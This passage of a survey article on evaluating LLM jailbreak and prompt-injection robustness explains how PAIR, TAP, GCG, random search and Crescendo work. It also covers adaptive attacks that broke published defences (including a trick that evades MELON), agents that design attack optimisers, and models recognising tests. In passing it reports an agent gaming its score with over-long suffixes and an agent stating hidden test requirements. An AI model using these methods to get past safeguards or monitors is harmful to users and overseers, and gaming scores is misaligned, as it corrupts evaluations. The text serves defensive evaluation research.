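The paper's count of queries per success also understates the queries an attacker needs, because it leaves out the behaviours on which PAIR failed. For Claude 1 the count is 13.7, but PAIR succeeded on only 3 of 100 behaviours. If each of the 97 failures used all 90 queries, PAIR made about 2,900 queries for every success. The same calculation gives about 120 for GPT-4 and 22 for Vicuna.

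### TAP

TAP extends PAIR with branching and pruning. As *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes it, in each round the attacker writes several variations of every surviving prompt, and an evaluator model removes those that no longer ask for the original information. The remaining prompts go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's answers from 1 to 10, and TAP keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.

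The size of the tree depends on its branching factor (the number of variations per prompt), its width (the number of prompts kept after each round) and its depth (the maximum number of rounds). Here is an invented search for the soup recipe with a branching factor of 3, a width of 2 and a depth of 3.

| Round | Prompts written | Off topic, never sent | Sent to target | Scores | What happens next |
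|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2, 5 | Keep both |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1, 4, 6, 7 | Keep the 6 and the 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3, 8, 10 | Stop at the 10, with two prompts unsent |

The off-topic prompt in the first round might have asked how to make soup in general. The target would have answered it, but the answer would have been useless. The attacker wrote 15 prompts, and the search sent 9 of them to the target.

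Mehrotra and colleagues used a branching factor of 4, a width of 10 and a depth of 10. They give the maximum number of queries as the product of the three, which is 400. The true maximum is $4 + 16 + 8\times 40 = 340$, because the first two rounds have fewer than ten prompts to branch from. Most searches ended far sooner. Even with GPT-4 as the evaluator, a search cost less than three dollars per request.

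The TAP paper also tests what branching and the off-topic check each contribute, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Full TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, success fell to 48% and the average rose to 33.1 queries. Without the off-topic check, success was 72% and the average was 55.4 queries. Removing the check lowered success despite the extra queries because off-topic prompts can fill all ten places in the tree and push out more promising ones.

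### Many prompts, no conversation

PAIR and TAP are single-turn attacks from the target's side, although their transcripts can look like a conversation between two chatbots. Only the attacker keeps a history of the exchange. Chao and colleagues state that the target in PAIR answers each candidate prompt without any context or history, and TAP also sends the target only the new prompt. Even the fifteenth prompt therefore arrives in an empty conversation, as a benchmark item would.

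This is cross-session search, as in the 15 fresh conversations that Jain and colleagues allow their attacker. Crescendo instead builds up to its request over several turns of one conversation, with the earlier turns still in the target's context. In cross-session search, the target has no record of the prompts it has already refused, so it can't use them to detect the attack. A provider that compares the prompts from one account, however, might notice 20 versions of the same question in ten minutes.

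The search happens outside the conversation, so its output is an ordinary single-turn prompt. Testers can therefore store the results of PAIR and TAP in a static benchmark.

### The early results

Mehrotra and colleagues compared all three methods on 50 requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the share of requests on which each method succeeded, with the mean number of queries in brackets.

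| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% (256,000) | 94% (14.7) | 98% (11.8) |
| Llama 2 7B | 54% (256,000) | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |
| GPT-4 | needs weights | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
| GPT-4o | needs weights | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| Claude 3 Opus | needs weights | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |

These numbers depend on the judge and the list of requests. Mehrotra and colleagues took the GCG figures from an early version of the PAIR paper, where GCG succeeded on 54% of behaviours on Llama 2. A later version used other behaviours and a stricter judge, Llama Guard, and GCG succeeded on 2% on the same model. The algorithm and the size of the search were the same, so "GCG on Llama 2" could refer to either result.

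Repeating a plain request can also break a model without any search. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared TAP, with a budget of 80 queries per behaviour, with sending the plain request 80 times. On Vicuna, the plain request eventually succeeded on 98% of behaviours and TAP on 75%, so a high TAP score on a weak model may be very little evidence that its search helps. On GPT-4o, the search did help, as TAP succeeded on 36% of behaviours and plain repetition on 11%.

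### Random search

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes a method much simpler than GCG that broke Llama 2 on all 50 requests tested. On the same requests, the PAIR and TAP results alone make Llama 2 look close to unbreakable.

Their attack uses no gradients or attacker model, but it needs the log-probabilities of the target model's first output token, which some commercial services provide. They write a prompt template by hand for the target model, insert the request, and append a 25-token suffix. The search then changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and checks whether a compliant first word, such as "Sure", has become more likely. If it has, the search keeps the change; otherwise it returns to the previous suffix. It runs for at most 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts, though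 one run was usually enough.

The starting point of the search mattered a great deal. On Llama 2 7B, the template alone had a 0% success rate, and adding random search raised it to 50%. Andriushchenko and colleagues then raised it to 100% by starting the search for harder requests from suffixes that had worked on easy ones.

Fitting the template to the model also helped. On GPT-4o, the standard template used by Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on none of the requests, and adding random search made little difference. When they rewrote the template for GPT-4o, using log-probabilities as a guide, it succeeded on 72% of requests without search and 100% with it. On R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist GCG, the standard template with random search and reused suffixes succeeded on only 12%. R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts made of a request followed by a suffix. Andriushchenko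 and colleagues switched to a template that includes an example for the model to imitate, and that template alone succeeded on 90%.

Here a person chooses the template, and a random search then completes the attack. The paper concludes that no single method worked well on every model, and that even a large suite of static attacks can badly overestimate robustness. By the same reasoning, running PAIR or TAP live gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and on Llama 2 that bound was very loose.

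### Results on models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models resist these methods much better. Luo and Han tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on the 100 behaviours of JailbreakBench. With a budget of 15 queries, GCG prompts made on other models succeeded on 2% of behaviours, while the plain request succeeded on 5%. A difference of three behaviours could be chance, but the GCG suffixes clearly didn't help. TAP succeeded on 17% with 80 queries, compared with 9% for repeating the plain request.

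SeqBreak, a fixed template that disguises the request, was a stronger attack than TAP in the same study. It broke 60% of behaviours on Claude Sonnet 4 with a budget of 36 queries. An attack that adapts to its target is stronger than a fixed one only if it can find a prompt at least as good, and a mediocre attacker model making local edits may never find a very good template.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the most recent results, from attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. PAIR's success rate was 7.7% against Opus 4.8 and 4.7% against Fable 5, but it was run on only some of the harm categories. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or splitting it into pieces, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts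 on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

On Opus 4.8, TAP's success rate per request was at least eight times that of the six fixed disguises combined. The disguises succeeded 80 times in total, so even if each success was on a different request, they broke at most 1.0% of requests. Per attempt, TAP's success rate was 50 times as high, but Franco counts a whole TAP search as one attempt and the six disguises tried on each request as six. Much of the factor of 50 could therefore come from how attempts are counted.

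There are several reasons to think that a serious attacker would do better than 8.8%:

- With the settings Franco used, TAP could send at most 24 queries per request, compared with 340 in the original paper.
- The attackers were open models of 27 and 32 billion parameters with their refusals removed, presumably much weaker than their targets.
- A success had to convince four of five judge models, and the panel saw only the responses that a faster scorer had already flagged.
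- That scorer was too generous in PAIR's case. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes it flagged on Opus 4.8, and since PAIR stops at the first flagged success, many searches probably ended early with nothing.

Fable 5's advantage under TAP depends largely on counting empty replies as failed attacks. It returned an empty reply to almost half of all TAP and persuasion prompts. When Franco counted only the prompts that got a non-empty reply, TAP succeeded on 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. This suggests that Fable 5 is about as easy to break as Opus 4.8 when it answers. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether harmful text comes out, because an empty reply is harmless.

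Only the developer of a closed model can run GCG on it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that GCG attacks built on open models succeeded less than 1% of the time against GPT-5. That result covers only strings transferred from other models, so it doesn't show how well GCG would work for an attacker who had GPT-5's weights.

### Agents that design new optimisers

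Attack methods that require access to the model's weights are still improving, and AI systems now do some of that work. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms, a script to score new ones and a fixed amount of computation, then asked them for a better algorithm. Unlike PAIR's attacker, which writes prompts, these agents write the program that searches for prompts. The agent reads the existing results, writes a new variant, runs it, checks the score and repeats, without human involvement.

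One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The algorithms searched for a suffix that would make it label a harmful message as safe. Each algorithm optimised its suffix on one harmful query, and the researchers then tested that suffix on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm, an improved version of GCG, succeeded on 48%. Two independent runs with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent produced algorithms that reached 75% and 80%.

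In a second experiment, the agents developed algorithms on three small models, without access to the eventual target. They tried to make these models output random strings of ten tokens, so that tricks specific to one kind of request wouldn't help. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published algorithm succeeded on 82%, even after an automated search had tuned its settings.

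Most of the gains came from recombining existing methods and adjusting their settings. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on the practice task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. Towards the end of one run it also began to game the score, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. This lowered the training loss but didn't help on new queries.

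Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. *Claudini* automates much of the work and recommends attacks of this kind as the minimum that any new defence should withstand. But people still chose what to optimise, and they had to understand the defence to work out which output would make the safety filter allow a message. The method also needs gradients, so it doesn't apply directly to closed models. Nasr and colleagues use other methods, including reinforcement learning and genetic search.

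### What a replay leaves out

Suppose a tester runs PAIR on one model, saves the prompts that worked, and sends them to another model two years later. If the conditions from the previous section hold, the result is a valid lower bound. But it does not measure the second model's resistance to PAIR, because the tester never ran PAIR on that model.

Static benchmarks most obviously lack feedback, because nobody revises a stored prompt after a refusal. Chao and colleagues took prompts that PAIR had found on undefended models and replayed them on the same models behind the SmoothLLM defence. On Vicuna, success fell from 88% to 39%. They call this a static evaluation, so the drop doesn't show what PAIR would find if it could query the defended model. Mehrotra and colleagues did let TAP query defended models. With Llama Guard screening GPT-4's answers, TAP's success fell only from 90% to 84%. The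 defences differ, so the two drops aren't directly comparable, but only the second test let the attacker revise its prompts against the defended model.

A stored prompt is also fitted to the model on which the search found it. In a single GCG run by Zou and colleagues, success on other models rose for roughly the first half and then declined as the loss on the source models fell, which suggests that the suffix was overfitting. *Claudini* reports a similar effect with queries. The best published algorithm reached a loss of 0.02 on the query it was optimised for and 0.91 on new ones. The best agent-designed algorithm had a higher loss on the original query, at 0.13, but a much lower loss on new ones, at 0.23. More optimisation against the source model or query can therefore make a prompt less useful for a benchmark.

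Transfer can also fail completely on a model that is easy to break in some other way. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that prompts optimised on GPT-4 succeeded on every request with Claude 3 Sonnet and on none with Claude 3 Opus. They then broke Claude 3 Opus on every request by writing the first words of its reply, which Anthropic's interface allowed at the time. (Some threat models exclude this.)

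Saving only the successful prompt also discards the search's query budget. In an extreme case, the attacker learns nothing from feedback, and every prompt it writes has a 2% chance of working each time it is sent. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a search with 90 queries succeeds about 84% of the time. If the tester saves the prompt that happened to work and sends it once more, it succeeds 2% of the time, even on the same model. Real searches find better prompts than this, and luck matters much less when the target always gives its most likely answer.

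Saving only the successful prompts creates a further bias. Every stored prompt has worked at least once on the source model, so that model will look unusually weak on the resulting benchmark. A newer model will look better by comparison, even if a fresh search would break both equally often. Testers comparing models with stored attacks should probably leave out the models used to find them.

How much a replay loses depends on how much the search relied on feedback, which seems to vary across recent models. In Franco's tests, roughly half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round, before the attacker had seen any reply from the target. Persuasive rewrites, which are produced in one pass without feedback and so could be stored in advance, worked on 7.6% of requests against Fable 5.1, close to TAP's 8.8%. Against Fable 5 they worked on only 0.4%, compared with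 5.0% for TAP.

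## Do low static scores survive attacks built for the defence?

A defence can do well against stored attacks because nobody has yet designed an attack for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025, published at USENIX Security in 2026), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues attacked each one with the method they thought most likely to work, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

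### The defences and the attack loop

The 12 defences belong to four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a protective prompt that an optimiser has tuned against known attacks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
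- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that try to spot malicious text.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates its method before proposing more. GCG, PAIR and TAP also follow these steps. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of the loop.

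The gradient version was GCG, run only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacker model has 32 separate sessions per item, with five tries in each, and receives the system's response and a score after every try. Training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. The attacker model also receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

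The search version keeps a pool of earlier attempts. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites some of them into eight new candidates, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. Grades help the search because a yes-or-no result would give it nothing to improve on until its first success. The search can send up to 800 queries per scenario.

The human version was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed in injections and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

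An attacker that optimises a score can learn to raise it in ways that reveal nothing about the defence. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker did this by repeating a string many times. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks compared

They tested eight of the defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works on a user's task while reading text that contains an injection. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, first for AgentDojo's standard fixed template and then for the search. MetaSecAlign has its own column because it is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

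| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 | 0 → 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 | 0 → 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 | 0 → 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 | 0 → 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 | 0 → 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 | 0 → 49 |
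| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 | 0 → 56 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 | 0 → 71 |

Nasr and colleagues summarise their results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as attack success rising from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which already resists the fixed attack template. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the template's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so it was already clear from the static test that the defence did very little there. Success did not exceed 95% on GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

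MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo, and the search reached 96%. (The 5% in the table is for one particular template.)

The GPT-5 Mini column best shows how little we can learn from a static score of zero. The template never worked on this model, with or without a defence, so all eight set-ups tied on the static test. Under the search, the attack's success rate ranged from 47% to 81% across them. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

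PIGuard resisted the attacks best among the filters, with an attack success rate of 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search run without knowledge of this design succeeded in 76% of scenarios, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker knew the design, the search soon found injections that told the agent to behave differently if its task was to summarise, and success rose to 95%.

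Nasr and colleagues tested the other four defences on different benchmarks. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded on 98% of behaviours against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case against StruQ. GCG reached 96% against RPO. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as evidence of an injection. The attack redefined the user's task without stopping the model from repeating the key, and the target model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

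Other researchers have obtained similar results. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that Schwinn and Geisler had already broken both released Circuit Breakers models on every attempt by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against indirect injection in 2025, succeeding more than 50% of the time against each.

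*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its injections against the system being tested, also found that PIGuard reduced static success to 0.0% on every model. Its adaptive attack succeeded at a substantial rate against most of the defences that had stopped the static attack. But against a few weak defences, it did worse than the fixed template. In line with Goodfellow's advice, counting a scenario as broken if either attack works avoids this problem.

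### People and automated search

The human competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and only one had to succeed, whereas the search ran once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues think restarts would have helped the search considerably.

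The difference is much smaller between the search and individuals. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two. The competition is therefore good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but rather weak evidence that a skilled person outperforms the search.

Most submissions failed, but participants eventually broke every challenge in the competition. In the Spotlighting challenge on GPT-5 Mini, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded.

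### Why fixed attacks give low scores

The most direct explanation is that developers build defences using published attacks, then test them on those attacks or close variants. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such training carries over to other attacks. They trained a small Qwen model to resist injections using only fixed attack templates. The training reduced the attack success rate from 33.3% to 26.0% on types of fixed attack the model hadn't seen, and from 57.5% to 50.0% (three fewer cases out of 40) under a genetic search similar to that of Nasr and colleagues.

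Adding attacks from an adaptive attacker to the training data doesn't automatically solve this. He and colleagues tried it with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which settled on two templates that worked and produced variations of them. The resulting model resisted attacks like those in its training data, but the success rate of one unseen type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They argue that most defences check whether text looks like an injection, so an attacker can keep the same goal and change the wording until the text no longer looks like one.

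Filters can also learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts and measured their AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, a classifier using Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each collection in turn and tested on it, AUC fell to 0.912, even though no attacker had adapted to the classifier. Some collections contain only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a classifier can score well by learning each collection's style.

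Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a larger drop. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall of ten filter models, classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The two sets aren't well matched, since 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were, and many of the new attacks were disguised as business or research requests. The difference in harmless prompts can't account for the whole drop, because even if all of Qwen3Guard's errors on the public set were missed attacks, it caught about 85% of the public attacks and at most 36% of the new ones. But the change in style might explain much of the remaining drop, so the result doesn't establish that Qwen3Guard had seen the public prompts in training.

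Test prompts do leak into training data, though by very different amounts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked a collection of safety-training data against three sets of harmful test prompts. The training data overlapped with 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, and 185 of these were exact copies. The overlap was only 2 of 520 prompts for AdvBench and 3 of 200 for the unsafe part of XSTest. A model trained to refuse those exact BeaverTails prompts could do well on them without refusing the same requests in other words. (The researchers removed the overlapping prompts before reporting their results.)

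Leakage may be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) cites audits in which, in 23% of its attempts, an agent stated hidden test requirements that it had not been given. Its predecessor never did so. The paper also found that some models could write out complete benchmark questions and answers before any fine-tuning. These were general benchmarks, and neither paper measures how much leaked prompts lower a published jailbreak score.

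Some models also recognise tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that models wrote in their reasoning that they might be under test in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses, depending on the model and benchmark. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused 79.8% of the time when their reasoning mentioned a safety test, and less often when it mentioned no test. This correlation doesn't show that suspecting a test causes refusal, since a blatantly harmful prompt may cause both.

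Researchers have tried to establish whether test awareness affects compliance by altering a model's internal activations. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) suppressed test awareness in a Qwen3 model, and the model's compliance with harmful tasks presented as real rose from 20.1% to 41.8%. However, the paper also reports more compliance when it increased test awareness, so altering the activations may itself weaken refusal.

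Feng and colleagues provide some support for that suspicion. When they held the 5,000 neurons most associated with talk of testing at their usual values, refusals became less frequent. But refusals also fell in responses that never mentioned a test, and the loss of the test-related text explained only 4–10% of the decrease. About half of the decrease came from a part of the neurons' output that acts directly on refusal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) lists conflicting results from other groups. One found that voiced awareness has little causal effect in open models, and another found that it raises refusals in Kimi K2.5.

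Models recognising that they were being tested probably explains little of the gap Nasr and colleagues found between fixed and adaptive attacks, because both used the same AgentDojo tasks. A model could recognise a test from a well-known attack template, but the developer's familiarity with that template is a simpler explanation for the gap.

### Are the attackers realistic?

The main objection to these results is that few real attackers have so much computation or feedback. The search against filters, for example, used the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who plants an injection in a web page may never learn whether an agent read it, let alone what confidence score a filter gave it.

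Some defence papers still limit their claims for this reason. *RAISED* (October 2026) claims robustness only to injections written without querying the defended model, and describes repeated querying as an additional capability. The paper also reports an adaptive attack, but the attack got no signal it could use to improve. The paper rightly does not count this failed run as evidence of robustness.

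Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to test whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They assume the attacker knows the design, following Kerckhoffs's principle, and has plenty of computing power. A defence may legitimately rely on an attack needing too much computation, as much of cryptography does, but the attack must then be beyond current technology. A defence that a group of rented graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

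This is a good reply to anyone who calls a defence robust without qualification. It doesn't help estimate how many attacks will succeed next month, and the study doesn't measure what resources a real attacker would need to succeed or how likely they would be to get caught. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

Their data do suggest that the budgets were often modest. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries to reach their first success, depending on the model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The search also succeeded in 76% of scenarios against MELON without information about its design, and the competition's participants didn't know that a defence might be present. However, they could see the agent's reasoning, which an outside attacker usually can't.

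The gap partly reflects the number of attempts. The static figure comes from one template, while the search can make up to 800 queries and needs only one success. Nasr and colleagues don't report a control in which an attacker sends hundreds of varied injections without using feedback, so their results don't separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of trying again.

In a small experiment of this kind, *CoER* (2026) gave an attacker model up to three injections per case against a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. With full feedback on its earlier attempts, the attacker succeeded in 38.8% of 1,187 cases. Without any feedback, it succeeded in 29.6%, about three quarters as often. The attacker had already been trained, which may have taught it much of what feedback would otherwise provide, and feedback probably matters more in a longer search. Still, the result suggests that a skilled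 attacker can succeed in many cases without feedback.

Counting queries is also a poor way to measure the effort an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes plotting attack success against the total computation used, because a query in one attack can take far more computation than a query in another. Larger models took much more computation to break with gradient attacks but hardly more with low-compute templates. *AutoPI* (2026) reports success as a function of the number of attempts, which at least lets readers choose the number they think is realistic.

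### Defences that have held up better

Nasr and colleagues left out an important group of defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. An injection can't change the plan, so it is bound to fail in most of their scenarios. The 12 broken defences are therefore not a fair sample of the defences available. However, an agent that plans ahead can't do tasks in which it must decide what to do from what it reads.

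Ordinary code can also help when a program can recognise the harmful outcome. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is much harder to write for an email that the agent should not have sent.

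*AttriGuard* (2026), which tries to identify what caused each tool call, reports adaptive attack success rates of 6.56% on Gemini 2.5 (4 of 61 cases) and 9.84% on Llama (6 of 61). Raising the budget on Gemini from 200 to 500 queries produced no more successes. The developers ran these attacks themselves, and the image-classifier defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had mostly passed their inventors' adaptive tests too.

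A June 2026 paper by He and colleagues tests a new defence, RETA, in more detail. RETA trains an agent to check before each action whether its planned tool calls follow from the user's request. An attacker model generates the training attacks, earning a reward for succeeding and a further reward for using a strategy unlike its earlier ones.

He and colleagues first report that older defences do worse under adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% across defences, and the strongest adaptive attack averaged 41.8%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the fixed rate uses 420 cases, while the adaptive rate uses 40 cases chosen because a fixed attack had already worked on them when the model had no defence. The higher adaptive rate could therefore come from the choice of cases.

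A fairer approach is to compare each defence with the undefended model on the same cases. The table shows this comparison for Qwen3-4B, using averages over five types of fixed attack and six adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Static ASR (420 cases) | Reduction from no defence | Adaptive ASR (40 cases) | Reduction from no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | – | 32.1% | – |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49% | 16.3% | 49% |
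| PIGuard | 3.3% | 90% | 33.8% | none |
| MELON | 3.9% | 88% | 20.8% | 35% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 89% | 12.5% | 61% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 91% | 2.9% | 91% |

PIGuard blocks nine tenths of the fixed attacks but gives no measurable protection against the adaptive ones, so the choice of cases doesn't explain the drop. Prompt Sandwiching is mediocre on the static test but does just as well against these adaptive attacks. A buyer would choose PIGuard based on the static results but Prompt Sandwiching based on the adaptive ones.

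RETA did best in both columns. Its worst result on Qwen3-4B was against genetic search, which succeeded in 3 of 40 cases, or 7.5%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 20%, even if we treat them as a random sample. But under adaptive attack, the agent completed the user's task 55.8% of the time with RETA, compared with 69.2% with MetaSecAlign, the best alternative.

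The attacks in this test were also fairly weak. At least one fixed attack had already worked on each of the 40 undefended cases, yet genetic search succeeded in only 57.5% of them, and the other five adaptive attacks in 35% or fewer. Genetic search had 200 queries per case, a quarter of what Nasr and colleagues allowed. All six adaptive attacks are general-purpose, and the MELON result suggests that an attack designed for RETA would do better.

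He and colleagues also examined the attacks that succeeded. In some of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the injected goal was untrustworthy, and then called the tool that carried it out. They suggest this happened because the training reward depended on the outcome of the whole task, not on whether each action followed from the reasoning before it.

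## What can an attacker do over several turns that one prompt cannot?

PAIR and TAP send every prompt in a new conversation, but someone using a chatbot can answer its reply and keep going. Write $q_t$ for the attacker's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ for the model's reply. In a conversation, the model draws each reply from a distribution that depends on the latest message and on everything before it:

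$$r_t \sim \pi_{\text{model}}\left(\,\cdot \mid q_1, r_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, q_t\right).$$

In cross-session search, the reply depends only on $q_t$. The benchmark by Jain and colleagues works this way, although they call it multi-turn in the title. When they counted only the attacker's first round, the success rate was 0–1%, so nearly all of the attacker's successes come from later rounds.

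A single-turn attack is a conversation that stops after one turn, so an attacker who can hold a conversation has every option a single-turn attacker has. By the earlier argument about $S$ and $A$, their best success rate can't be lower than the single-turn attacker's.

After several turns, the conversation history contains replies that the model wrote, which a single prompt normally can't supply. An attacker can paste an invented conversation into one prompt, but the model receives the invented replies as part of the user's message. Some APIs let the caller edit the model's earlier replies, which removes much of this difference. A real conversation can therefore add less to an attack if the threat model allows such editing.

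### Escalating, splitting and reframing

In gradual escalation, the attacker opens with a harmless question about the topic and moves towards the goal in small steps. To get the soup recipe, the attacker might first ask about the family's cooking, then about what they eat in winter, and later ask the model to write out how they make it. In that later request, "it" refers to something the model brought up.

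*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) tested how much the earlier turns matter by trying to get the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write a paragraph containing a swear word, a fairly mild goal. The first message asked about the history of English profanity, the second about the history of a particular swear word, and the third for a paragraph using it. The model tended to begin refusals with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of those two words to estimate how likely it was to comply.

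| Messages in the conversation | Estimated compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the third names the word | under 1% |

Leaving out the innocuous first question cut compliance with the third message from 99.9% to 17.3%. The last row is more surprising because both versions of the third message ask for the same thing. Russinovich and colleagues take it as evidence that referring to the model's own output works better than stating the goal. They also rebuilt the model's second reply one sentence at a time and found that compliance generally rose as they added text. Compliance still reached 100% when they removed the most influential sentence. These results come from one example on one old model, so the effect may usually be much smaller.

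An attacker can also split a request into parts that look harmless. The attacker might ask for the soup's ingredients in one message, the quantities in another and the cooking times in a third, then put the recipe together. A filter that checks each message separately may find nothing to block. In Jigsaw Puzzle, one of the attacks that *SEMA-Auto* uses for comparison, the attacker sends the request itself in fragments and asks the model to reassemble it. This succeeded on 57.3% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4.1 mini but only 1.2% against GPT-4o. A judge that reads only the last reply can also miss a recipe spread over several replies.

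After a refusal, the attacker can reframe the request by giving it a different purpose, a fictional setting or a narrower scope. PAIR does this too, but always in a new conversation. Within one conversation, the refusal stays in the history, where it may make the model more cautious. Many chat interfaces let users edit sent messages, so an attacker can replace the refused message and remove the refusal from the model's context.

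### Crescendo

Crescendo is the best-known escalation attack. Russinovich and colleagues first carried it out by hand and then automated it, with GPT-4 as both the attacker and the judge. One run goes like this:

1. The attacker reads the goal, its earlier questions, summaries of the replies and their scores, and writes the next question.
2. The target answers with the conversation so far as context.
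3. A judge checks for a refusal or a triggered content filter. If it finds one, the program deletes the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, and the attacker writes a new one. This step is known as backtracking.
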